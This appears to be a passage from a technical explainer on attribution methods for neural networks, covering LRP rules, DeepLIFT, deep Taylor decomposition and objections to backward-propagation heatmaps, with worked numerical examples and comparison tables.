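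*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) states the equivalence for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is too broad. Some networks cap the ReLU at 6. At z = 12 the capped function outputs 6, so the ratio a/z is 0.5, but the slope is 0. So LRP-0 passes relevance through the neuron, but gradient × input does not.

### Running LRP as an altered backward pass

The same algebra shows how to compute LRP for other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues keep the ratio a_k/z_k in place of the slope and prove that LRP-ε, when ε is negligible, equals

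R_i = x_i · ∂ᵍf/∂x_i

Here ∂ᵍ denotes an ordinary backward pass that uses g(z) = σ(z)/z in place of the derivative σ′(z) of each activation function σ. A programmer therefore only has to override the activation function's derivative, run the usual backward pass and multiply the result by the input. Ancona and colleagues did this in TensorFlow with a function of a few lines.

Current software for language models works in the same way. LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* derives the replacement for the slope of SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that computes z times the sigmoid of z. The replacement is the ratio of output to input, which for SiLU is the sigmoid of z and always lies between 0 and 1. The true slope can be negative. At z = −2, it is −0.09, while the ratio is 0.12. Attention and normalization layers need different replacements.

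Because the computation takes one forward and one backward pass, a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second, according to Samek and colleagues.

The ratio σ(z)/z is a sensible substitute for the slope only if σ(0) = 0. In that case, it is the average slope between 0 and z, and it approaches the true slope as z goes to zero. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so the ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, concentrating the scores on a few features.

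LRP-γ requires a further change because its backward pass must also use the enlarged weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that the αβ rule lies outside Ancona and colleagues' scheme, and describes the rule as a game in which two players trace routes from the output back to the inputs. They choose each connection with a probability proportional to its contribution, and the turn passes to the other player whenever a route crosses a negative weight. To get an input's score, the weighted frequency of routes that reach it on one player's side is reduced by the frequency on the other's, and the difference is multiplied by the output. Negative scores thus come from routes that cross an odd number of negative weights.

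### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

DeepLIFT replaces activations with differences in activation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the method. It runs the network once on a baseline x′ and records the values ā_j and z̄_k of every neuron, then once on the input. The relevance at the top is f(x) − f(x′), and the propagation rule is

R_j = Σ_k [ (a_j − ā_j) w_jk / (z_k − z̄_k) ] · R_k

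The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the denominator and receives no relevance. The parts add up exactly, so relevance is conserved relative to the baseline. If z_k and z̄_k are almost equal, the software uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

For the two-input network and the baseline (0, 0), the outer neuron's z rises from −1 to 1. The inputs contribute 3 and −1 to this rise of 2, so the scores are (1.5, −0.5). For the saturated neuron 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the argument of the ReLU falls by 2 and its output falls by 1. The ratio of the output change to the argument change is 1/2, so the input receives the full score of 1.

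DeepLIFT also avoids a jump in scores at thresholds. For the function ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input gives x a score of zero when x is just below 10. When x is just above 10, the output is barely above zero, but gradient × input gives x a score slightly above 10 and assigns −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 gives x a score equal to the small output.

In Ancona and colleagues' formulation, DeepLIFT multiplies x_i − x′_i by a backward pass with the local derivative

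g(z) = (σ(z) − σ(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

This is the average slope of the activation function between its reference and actual arguments. If the baseline is zero, there are no biases and σ(0) = 0, then all reference values are zero and DeepLIFT is the same as LRP-0.

Integrated gradients also average slopes, and for both small examples above they give the same scores as DeepLIFT. The methods diverge when one nonlinear neuron feeds another, because the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of their averages. For f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) + x2 − 1) at (3, 2), with baseline (0, 0), the output is 3. The inner neuron has an average slope of 2/3 and the outer one 3/4. DeepLIFT multiplies these averages, giving x1 the score 3 · 2/3 · 3/4 = 1.5 and x2 the score 2 · 3/4 = 1.5. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both neurons are active for the last 60 per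 cent of the way and the outer neuron is inactive before that, so integrated gradients give x1 the score 3 · 0.6 = 1.8 and x2 the score 2 · 0.6 = 1.2.

DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs many, and Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' results were highly correlated on most of the networks they tested. The formula above is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. A variant called RevealCancel treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) also describes DeepSHAP, which extends DeepLIFT by replacing the single reference with a distribution of references.

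### Products, gates and pooling

The Rescale rule fails when a network multiplies two activations, because it defines no average slope for a product, so software uses the ordinary gradient instead. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2) to show that this breaks conservation. At (3, 2) with a zero baseline, each factor is 2 and the output is 4, but each input scores 4, for a total of 8.

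Such products occur in LSTMs, networks that read a sequence word by word and keep a memory. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a signal to control how much of it enters or leaves the memory. Samek and colleagues describe three ways for LRP to divide the relevance of the product: give it all to the signal, split it equally, or split it in proportion to the two values. All three conserve relevance. Giving everything to the signal, which amounts to treating the gate as a fixed weight, clearly performed best in comparisons on standard LSTMs.

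Samek and colleagues tested this rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects. They used it in the LSTM that reads the question, used LRP-ε for the LSTM's other layers, and applied the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 to the parts that process the picture. For counting questions, the words that LRP most often ranked among the three most relevant were "what", "how" and "many". With gradient × input, they were "things", "objects" and "the". In individual examples, the heatmaps over the words did not clearly favour either method, but the researchers judged LRP's heatmaps over the pictures clearly better.

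Other layers are easier to handle. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest of several activations and passes all its relevance back to that activation. An average-pooling layer is linear, so the ordinary rules apply. After training, batch normalization rescales activations by constants, which one can merge into the neighbouring layer's weights before running LRP.

### Different rules at different depths

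Early applications used one rule for the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) shows the results for VGG-16 on a photograph of a cat and a dog, with separate heatmaps for the classes "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". LRP-0 produced intricate, noisy heatmaps. The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 produced clean ones, but they highlighted the same areas for both classes.

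This happens because the αβ rule with β = 0 ignores negative contributions. A neuron that responds to pointed ears may raise the cat score and lower the dog score, but the rule discards the second effect. This leaves the neurons that respond strongly to the picture, regardless of which class is being explained.

Practitioners therefore combine rules. A typical composite uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output, the αβ rule or LRP-γ in the convolutional layers below, and a special rule at the input. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), for example, uses LRP-ε, LRP-γ and the zB rule, in that order.

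In the layers near the output, LRP-ε keeps the negative evidence that separates one class from another. The gradient is not yet very noisy there because it has passed back through only a few layers.

In the convolutional layers, the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of pixels that act together, which suppresses noise but also discards evidence against the class. Letzgus and colleagues report that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, brings the scores closer to Shapley values. This has a limit, since in the two-input example the scores are close to the Shapley values (1.5, −0.5) at γ = 1 but move away from them as γ grows further. Critics also argue that favouring positive contributions can make heatmaps insensitive to the deeper layers.

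The input layer needs a different rule because LRP-γ and the αβ rule assume that activations are not negative, but pixel values often are negative after preprocessing. Enlarging a positive weight on a negative pixel makes a negative contribution larger, whereas LRP-γ is meant to enlarge positive contributions. The zB rule, derived from deep Taylor decomposition, accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

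The flat rule, another option for the lowest layers, divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. It shows which region feeds into a neuron but not what in that region matters. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues extended the rule from the lowest three convolutional layers of VGG-16 to all of them, the heatmap changed from local features to a coarse blob over the animal. In a fully connected layer the flat rule would be useless, since every input would get the same score.

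LRP also assumes that the chosen class has a positive score. If the score is negative, LRP starts with negative relevance, and with β = 0 the relevance stays negative in every lower layer. Pixels that support the class then look like evidence against it.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside boxes people had drawn around the objects. Composites located the objects better than uniform rules did. The test assumes that the networks rely on the objects rather than the background, so the researchers checked this by covering each in turn with an average colour. On average, covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did, which supports the assumption for typical images but not for every image.

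The best combination also depends on the network and the task. Samek and colleagues note that LRP-ε worked well on a convolutional network for text, and that α = 1 and β = 0 is not selective enough for typical image classifiers but worked well for deciding which neurons to prune. They suggest these values as a default for an unfamiliar ReLU network because they leave no parameter to tune. Where an objective measure of quality exists, they suggest searching systematically over rules. Without such a measure, people tend to choose rules by how the explanations look. Ancona and colleagues warn that this favours explanations that match human expectations over those that reflect what the network does.

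## Deep Taylor decomposition: a root point for every neuron

Conservation allows many ways of dividing a neuron's relevance, and Bach and colleagues chose among them mainly by trial. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues posted in 2015 and published in a journal in 2017, instead derives propagation rules from the root-point formula. It treats each neuron's relevance as a small function of the activations in the layer below and expands that function at its own root, rather than looking for one root of the whole network.

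Suppose neuron j has relevance R_j and receives the values x_i from the layer below. The expansion is

R_j = Σ_i ∂R_j/∂x_i(r^(j)) · (x_i − r_i^(j)) + ε_j

Each neuron j has its own root r^(j), a set of lower-layer values at which the neuron's relevance would be zero. Each term of the sum is the relevance R_(i←j) that neuron j passes to neuron i. The rest of the procedure is the same as in LRP, and it conserves the output if all the remainders ε_j are zero.

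Expanding each neuron at its own root can account for output that a single expansion of the whole function misses. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), so f(3) = 3. The usable root of the whole function is x = 1, where the slope on the active side is 1, so a single expansion gives x a score of 1·(3 − 1) = 2, which is 1 less than the output. Deep Taylor decomposition expands the first neuron at 1, which gives 2, and the second at 2, which gives 1, for a total equal to the full output of 3.

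Montavon and colleagues also expect relevance to be easier to divide in a trained network, because its neurons tend to detect particular features at particular places. At the top layer, the method then only has to identify which neurons matter for "cat", and at the lowest layer it only has to divide relevance among a few neighbouring pixels.

### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

The method explains outputs that are never negative, where zero means the object is absent and a larger number means more evidence for it. Montavon and colleagues define three properties for this setting. A heatmap is conservative if its scores add up to f(x) for every input x. It is positive if no score is ever negative, and consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

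If the output is zero, a consistent heatmap must be blank. A heatmap that is only conservative could contain large positive and negative scores that cancel, which would be a strange explanation for detecting no object. But positivity also assumes that nothing in the image counts against the object. In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues, three of whom also developed deep Taylor decomposition, want trees to score below zero when a model classifies a scene as urban. In the two-input example, x2 lowers the output, but no consistent heatmap can show this.

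### A network with one hidden layer

Montavon and colleagues first work through a network in which the method needs no approximation. Hidden neuron j computes

a_j = ReLU(Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j), with b_j ≤ 0

and the output is the plain sum f(x) = Σ_j a_j. The hidden neurons detect features and the output pools them. Because no bias is positive, the output is zero when all inputs are zero, so the function always has a root.

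The first expansion divides the output among the hidden neurons. The relevance at the top is Σ_j a_j, and a root must make this sum zero. ReLU activations can't be negative, so the only admissible root has every activation equal to zero. The derivative with respect to each a_j is 1, so each hidden neuron receives R_j = 1·(a_j − 0) = a_j.

The second expansion divides each R_j among the inputs. Since R_j = a_j, it has a known formula:

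R_j = ReLU(Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

If R_j is zero, the input is already a root and there is nothing to pass down. If R_j is positive, the usable roots form the plane Σ_i r_i w_ij + b_j = 0, where the neuron is on the point of switching on. The gradient on the active side is the neuron's weight vector, so the parts are

R_(i←j) = w_ij (x_i − r_i^(j))

This is the formula for the linear model, applied to one neuron at a time. The parts add up to Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j = R_j for any root on the plane, so conservation again does not determine which root to use.

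### From a search direction to a propagation rule

To pick a root, Montavon and colleagues start at the input and move along a direction v until they reach the plane. The points on this line are r = x + t·v, and substituting them into the equation of the plane gives

t = −R_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij

The step from the root to the input is therefore x_i − r_i = v_i R_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij. Multiplying by the weight gives a propagation rule for any direction:

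R_(i←j) = [ v_i w_ij / Σ_i' v_i' w_i'j ] · R_j

Software needs only the direction v, whose length cancels, so it never has to compute the root. Deriving each rule means choosing a direction, checking that the line or segment stays within the set of possible inputs and contains a root, and substituting v into the formula.

The direction v = x, for example, leads from the input towards the origin. The rule then divides relevance in proportion to x_i w_ij, which is LRP-0 with the bias left out of the denominator. In the two-input example at (3, 1), the root on this segment is (1.5, 0.5) and the scores are (1.5, −0.5), which are conservative but not positive.

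The general formula has no separate bias term because the root already divides the bias among the inputs. Writing w_ij (x_i − r_i) as w_ij x_i − w_ij r_i separates each input's own contribution from a second term, and these second terms add up to b_j. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), which builds on the method, lists the root and the treatment of the bias as its two design choices. For a single active ReLU neuron expanded at a root, the choice of root also determines how the bias is divided. With the root (2.5, 1.5), the bias of −1 in the two-input example splits into −2.5 for x1 and +1.5 for x2.

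### The w², z+ and zB rules

The three main rules differ in which inputs they regard as possible. The w² rule allows any real numbers. It uses the root nearest to the input, which lies in the direction of the weights, so v_i = w_ij:

- root: r_i = x_i − w_ij R_j / Σ_i' w_i'j²
- rule: R_(i←j) = [ w_ij² / Σ_i' w_i'j² ] · R_j

Each neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every input, but the heatmap still varies between inputs because the relevances R_j do. For the input (3, 1) and weights 1 and −1, the root is (2.5, 1.5) and the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

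The nearest root can lie outside the range of possible inputs. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 2 at (3, 0), and its nearest root is (2, −1). If the inputs are themselves ReLU activations, they can never be negative. The rule also gives x2 a score of 1, although x2 is zero and contributes nothing.

The z+ rule is for inputs that can't be negative, such as the activations of a ReLU layer. It searches the segment between the input and a point where all inputs with positive weights are zero and the rest keep their values. At that point the weighted sum has no positive term and the bias isn't positive either, so the neuron is inactive, and the segment must contain a root. The direction is v_i = x_i where the weight is positive and 0 elsewhere. With w⁺ = max(0, w), this gives

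- root: r_i = x_i · (1 − R_j / Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j⁺) where w_ij > 0, and r_i = x_i elsewhere
- rule: R_(i←j) = [ x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j⁺ ] · R_j

In the two-input example, the segment runs from (0, 1) to (3, 1). The neuron switches on at (2, 1), so x1 gets the whole score and the attribution is (1, 0). For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (3, 0), the rule uses the root (1, 0) and gives x2 a score of 0. The rule is the same as the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, so the derivation gives a reason for parameters that people had chosen by trial.

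The zB rule is for pixels, which have a lowest value l_i ≤ 0 and a highest value h_i ≥ 0. The segment ends at the possible image that excites the neuron least, with every positively weighted pixel at its lowest value and every negatively weighted pixel at its highest. The direction is x_i − l_i for positive weights and x_i − h_i for negative ones. With w⁻ = min(0, w), the root and the rule are

- root: r_i = x_i − v_i R_j / Σ_i' v_i' w_i'j
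- rule: R_(i←j) = [ (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_i' (x_i' w_i'j − l_i' w_i'j⁺ − h_i' w_i'j⁻) ] · R_j

The numerator equals (x_i − l_i) w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i) w_ij⁻. Neither product can be negative, since the second multiplies two numbers that are at most zero. A bright pixel therefore receives relevance if its weight is positive. A dark pixel receives it if its weight is negative, so the empty centre of a handwritten 0 can count as evidence for a 0.

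The table applies the rules to the two-input example. For non-negative inputs, that network is a single neuron with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −1. The zB rows use a lowest value of 0 for both inputs and a highest value of 4 for x1.

| Rule | Direction v at (3, 1) | Root | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = x | (3, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| w² | (1, −1) | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
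| z+ | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| zB, x2 at most 2 | (3, −1) | (2.25, 1.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| zB, x2 at most 10 | (3, −9) | (2.75, 1.75) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last two rows explain the same prediction of the same network and differ only in the highest value that x2 could have taken. Changing that limit raises x2's share of the credit from a quarter to three quarters. The image format sets the limits for pixels, but someone has to choose them for a feature such as income.

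Montavon and colleagues prove that the w², z+ and zB rules are consistent for every one-layer network of this kind, provided that the inputs lie in the rule's domain. The fractions for each neuron are non-negative and add up to 1, so the inputs receive all of its relevance and none receives a negative share. The fractions are undefined only when their denominator is zero. For the z+ and zB rules, this means that no input contributes positively to the neuron. Since the bias isn't positive, the neuron must then be inactive and has no relevance to pass on.

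The argument fails when the bias is positive. The neuron ReLU(1 − x) in the saturated example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, although its only weight is negative. The z+ rule would have to distribute a relevance of 0.5, but no input makes a positive contribution.

### Relevance in deeper layers

In the one-layer network the relevance of a hidden neuron is equal to its activation, so its dependence on the inputs is known exactly. With more layers this is no longer true. If the z+ rule has divided the relevance of the neurons k in the layer above, neuron j has the relevance

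R_j = a_j · c_j, where c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ R_k / Σ_j' a_j' w_j'k⁺

The factor c_j contains the activations of the other neurons in the same layer and the relevances of the layer above. These all change with the input, so the exact function is complicated and its roots are hard to find. Montavon and colleagues replace this function with a relevance model, a simpler function that predicts a neuron's relevance from activations in the layer below.

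Their first version, the min-max model, learns this function from data. It has the same structure as the one-layer network:

R̂ = Σ_m ReLU(Σ_i x_i u_im + s_m), with s_m = min(0, Σ_l R_l q_lm + d_m)

Here R̂ is the predicted relevance, the R_l are relevances from the layer above, and training fits u, q and d to minimise the mean squared difference between predicted and actual relevance. The bias s_m can only inhibit its unit, keeping it off if the layers above have detected nothing that matches the feature below, for instance when the feature is an edge in the background and the network has detected a cat. Because s_m is never positive and depends only weakly on the inputs x_i, the rules for the one-layer network still apply. But the model needs training, which may end in a poor solution, and the scores conserve the output only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

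A large network may have taken weeks to train, and few people would want to train further models just to explain it. The second version, the training-free model, avoids this by an assumption on which almost every practical use of deep Taylor decomposition rests:

R_k = a_k · c_k, where c_k is positive and stays constant while the activations below move to the root

Under this assumption, the relevance of neuron k is

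R_k = ReLU(Σ_j a_j (c_k w_jk) + c_k b_k)

This is an ordinary ReLU neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by c_k. This scaling doesn't move the roots, and c_k cancels from the fractions, so each rule keeps its form. Samek and colleagues note in their review that the choice of relevance model depends on the method that produced R_k. The derivation assumes that the layer above uses the z+ rule, which also keeps c_k positive. Every layer except the first must therefore use the z+ rule, while the first can use the w² or zB rule instead.

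The factor is not exactly constant, and the argument for treating it as constant is informal. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that a neuron's activation affects its own factor only through sums over many neurons, which dilute the effect. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and a hundred inputs, each with activation 1 and weight 1. Its output is 99. If its relevance is also 99, each input's factor is 99/100 = 0.99. If one input falls to zero, the factor becomes 98/99, which is almost the same. With only two such inputs, however, the factor is 1/2, and it drops to zero if either input does.

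The argument also applies to only one activation at a time. Neurons in a layer usually share inputs, so moving those inputs to one neuron's root point changes the other neurons' activations too.

The two-input example has very little dilution, and the assumption affects the answer. The z+ rule at the outer neuron gives all the relevance to the inner ReLU of x1. At positive inputs this relevance equals ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2), which also depends on x2, so an exact expansion could still give x2 a share, and expanding at the nearest root would give it half. The training-free model replaces this function with x1 times a constant factor of 1/3, which doesn't contain x2, so x1 keeps all the relevance. Sixt and Landgraf object that the factor can be constant at most within one linear region, and that the roots often lie outside that region.

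Pooling layers require a similar approximation. For both sum and max pooling, Montavon and colleagues write the output as the sum of the activations times a ratio, and treat the ratio as constant. It is constant if all the activations grow by the same factor or swap values. The relevance of the pooled value is then divided among the activations in proportion to their size. If two activations are 5 and 4.9 and the second rises to 5.1, a rule that gives all the relevance to the largest activation would move it from the first to the second, while the proportional rule would hardly change the split.

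For people designing a network they will later want to explain, the tutorial recommends keeping the biases at zero or below, using sum or average pooling, and using few fully connected layers, which tend to spread relevance over too many neurons. Most existing networks were built without regard to this advice.

The z+ rule can also be derived without roots. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, observe that deep Taylor decomposition derived its rules from local expansions, never by solving a stated optimisation problem. They require relevance to be conserved at every neuron and minimise its relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another, to a reference taken from the forward pass. If the reference consists of the positive contributions, the unique solution is the z+ rule. Other references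 give the αβ rule and LRP-0. The minimum is zero, so relevance flows back in exactly the proportions of the reference. One still has to choose the reference, much as one has to choose the root in deep Taylor decomposition.

In their experiments, the z+ rule conserved the output of VGG-16, whose hidden activations are never negative, up to rounding error once they counted the shares of the biases. The rule lost part of the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image network whose hidden values take both signs and so fall outside the rule's domain.

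### Detecting a digit next to a distractor

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on the pairs of handwritten digits for which the expansion of the whole network had lost a large fraction of the output. The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection. The network has to detect a 0, 1, 2 or 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9. The target is 100 for every positive example, which pushes the total relevance toward the same value for each of them. Pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and these are also the limits for the zB rule.

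The first network had one hidden layer of 400 neurons, and training kept all biases at or below zero so that the theory would apply. With the w² and zB rules, the scores added up to the output for every example plotted, and none was negative. The w² heatmaps were blurred and didn't quite line up with the strokes of the digits, presumably because the rule divides each neuron's relevance without using the pixel values. The zB heatmaps were blurred too, but they covered the whole digit and lined up with it.

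The proofs guarantee full conservation for any network of this form. The plots confirm that the software works and show how much relevance the whole-network expansion loses by comparison. They don't show whether the relevance lies on the right pixels, which the researchers judged from the pictures.

The second network tests the relevance models. Its first layer has 400 neurons, whose activations are summed in groups of four to give 100 values, and a second layer of 400 neurons feeds the output. The decomposition uses the z+ rule in the upper layer and the zB rule in the lower one, and was run once with a trained min-max model and once with the training-free model.

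| Method | Do the scores add up to the output? | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Does not divide the output | Uneven, with relevance on the border and the distractor |
| Whole-network expansion | No, part of the output is missing | Clean background, but some relevance on the distractor |
| Deep Taylor, min-max model | Nearly | Balanced, with less relevance on the distractor |
| Deep Taylor, training-free model | Yes | Similar to the min-max model |

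Montavon and colleagues took the similar heatmaps in the last two rows as a sign that the training-free model's approximations hold in practice. The similarity is some evidence for this, but the two methods are not independent. Both use the same rules in both layers, and the min-max model learned to predict relevances that the z+ rule had produced, so if that rule misplaced relevance in the upper layer, both methods would pass on the mistake. The network is also shallow, and its biases satisfy a condition that most networks' biases do not.

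### Heatmaps for ImageNet classifiers

The larger test used CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Searching for a root of the whole network would have taken too much computation, so Montavon and colleagues compared the training-free method only with sensitivity analysis, which also needs only one backward pass. They applied the zB rule to the first layer and the z+ rule to all the others, and added up each pixel's scores across its three colour channels.

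The researchers left both networks unchanged, which meant departing from the theory. They passed relevance through the normalization layers as if those layers weren't there. The networks also had positive biases, which the theory doesn't allow for. The researchers treated each one as an extra neuron that takes a share of the relevance, so the pixels' relevance may not add up to the whole output.

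The preprint shows deep Taylor heatmaps for eight of the photographs, which came from two public image collections. The heatmaps highlight a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, a motorcycle's wheels and two frogs, and give little relevance to the horizontal lines above the cat's head. Sensitivity analysis highlighted one frog more than the other and missed part of the shark's outline. The deep Taylor heatmaps were less clear for overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and for a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance fell on the background.

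GoogleNet's heatmaps were sharper than CaffeNet's, which Montavon and colleagues connect with GoogleNet's greater accuracy. A simpler cause may be that CaffeNet's first layer moves its filters across the image four pixels at a time, while GoogleNet's moves them two. The researchers could see these step sizes as a pattern in an enlarged heatmap of a volcano.

All these results rest on looking at a handful of pictures. The researchers did not delete the highlighted pixels to see whether the score fell, and referred readers to a separate study for measurements of similar methods. A heatmap that covers the shark's fin, as a person would hope, can't establish that the network relied on the fin.

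The supplement to the preprint compares the new rules with the older LRP rules, again by eye. Deep Taylor decomposition has no parameters to adjust, and its heatmaps looked much the same across networks and datasets. The best LRP parameters changed from case to case. For example, α = 2 and β = 1 suited CaffeNet but made the heatmaps too sparse for GoogleNet and full of negative relevance for the digits. With suitable parameters, though, LRP gave sharper heatmaps, showed less of the step pattern and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues could not explain this advantage and left it to future work.

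## Objections to backward propagation and the replies

The first users of deep Taylor decomposition judged its heatmaps by eye, but visual inspection cannot show whether the scores depend on the right things. Critics have since shown that some propagation rules give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Other rules give nearly the same heatmap for every class. Critics also object that the Taylor expansion does not determine the rules derived from it.

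### Two networks for the same function

The function in the two-input example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), also has a second form:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The first network subtracts 1 when it combines the two inputs, and the second subtracts it from x1 beforehand. The combined values differ only when x1 is below 1, and both networks then output 0. Since the networks give the same output for every input, implementation invariance requires the same scores for both.

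DeepLIFT gives different scores for f and g. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. In g, the argument of ReLU(x1 − 1) rises from −1 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 2, so its average slope is 2/3. The outer neuron has an average slope of 1, so the score is 3 · 2/3 = 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
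| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.6, −0.33) |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −0.5) | (4, −1) |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced this pair of networks in their appendix, where they report that every method they compared except integrated gradients gives the two networks different attributions. Whether LRP does so depends on the version. LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator equals gradient × input in any ReLU network, so it gives the same attributions to networks that compute the same function.

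Their explanation also needs a correction. They attribute the failure to the chain rule, which they say does not hold for finite differences, and write

Δf/Δg ≠ (Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δg)

If a system has input g, intermediate value h and output f, then Δf/Δg = (Δf/Δh)(Δh/Δg) whenever Δh is not zero, because Δh cancels. DeepLIFT therefore gives the same score however one writes a chain of neurons with one input each. The score can depend on how the network is written when several inputs meet in one neuron, because the neuron's average slope then depends on how those inputs change together.

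The z+ rule gives f and g the same attributions, but it fails on other pairs of networks that compute the same function. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests it on the image classifier VGG-19, modified so that each class score depends on only one cell of a grid of images. Any relevance assigned to the other cells is a mistake. Adding a linear layer that leaves the function unchanged makes the z+ rule move nearly all the relevance to those other cells.

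A much smaller network shows how this can happen. Suppose two neurons both compute 10·x2, and the next neuron computes x1 + 10·x2 − 10·x2, which equals x1. At (1, 1), the z+ rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the relevance in proportion to 1 and 10, so x1 scores 1/11 and x2 scores 10/11. Along the two routes, LRP-0 gives x2 scores of 10 and −10, which cancel.

Here the computation itself cancels everything that x2 contributes, so one cannot defend a difference between f and g by saying that LRP explains the computation and not just the function.

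The order of multiplication can also change LRP's scores. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The scores are (6, 6, 12) if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, and (12, 6, 6) if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give each input 8 in both cases.

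Some simplified transformers multiply three matrices, and the product is the same whichever adjacent pair is multiplied first. You et al. trained small networks of this kind on handwritten digits and found that the LRP scores for the two orders were not fully correlated.

### What backward propagation can offer in exchange

Implementation invariance is only one of the properties one might want. Conservation is another, and so is continuity, meaning that a small change in the input should change the scores only slightly. LRP can have an advantage on continuity, as the function max(x1, x2) shows. For positive inputs, either of these networks computes it:

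- ½ · [ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1 + x2)]
- ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The table gives the scores for two inputs that lie close together on either side of the diagonal.

| Method | Scores at (2.01, 2) | Scores at (2, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (2.01, 0) | (0, 2.01) |
| z+ rule, first network | (1.01, 1) | (1, 1.01) |
| z+ rule, second network | (0.01, 2) | (0, 2.01) |
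| Shapley value, zero replacement | (1.01, 1) | (1, 1.01) |

In every case, the scores add up to the output. When the smaller input becomes the larger one, integrated gradients moves the whole score to it, although the output hardly changes. The z+ rule's scores change smoothly in both networks, because the rule divides the relevance neuron by neuron and each neuron's contribution fades out gradually. But these scores depend on the network. The rule splits the credit almost evenly in the first network and gives nearly all of it to x2 in the second, even though the function is symmetric in the inputs.

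The Shapley value avoids this trade-off when the replacement values are fixed. It conserves the output, depends only on the function the network computes, and is continuous whenever the model is. But it needs many model runs, so for a large network the practical choice is often between scores that can change abruptly with a small change in the input and scores that depend on how the network is implemented.

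### Why the heatmap can ignore the class

A different objection concerns unmodified networks. For a given input, the z+ rule at each layer amounts to multiplying the relevances by a matrix. Each column lists the fractions of one upper-layer neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. These fractions are never negative. The heatmap is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance at the output.

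Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and that the two at the top detect cats and dogs. Each neuron passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30 per cent to the other one. For one layer and for two layers, the matrices are

Z = [0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7] and Z² = [0.58 0.42; 0.42 0.58]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first column is the heatmap for "cat" and the second is the heatmap for "dog".

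| Layers | Heatmap for "cat" | Heatmap for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 4 | (0.513, 0.487) | (0.487, 0.513) |
| 8 | (0.5003, 0.4997) | (0.4997, 0.5003) |

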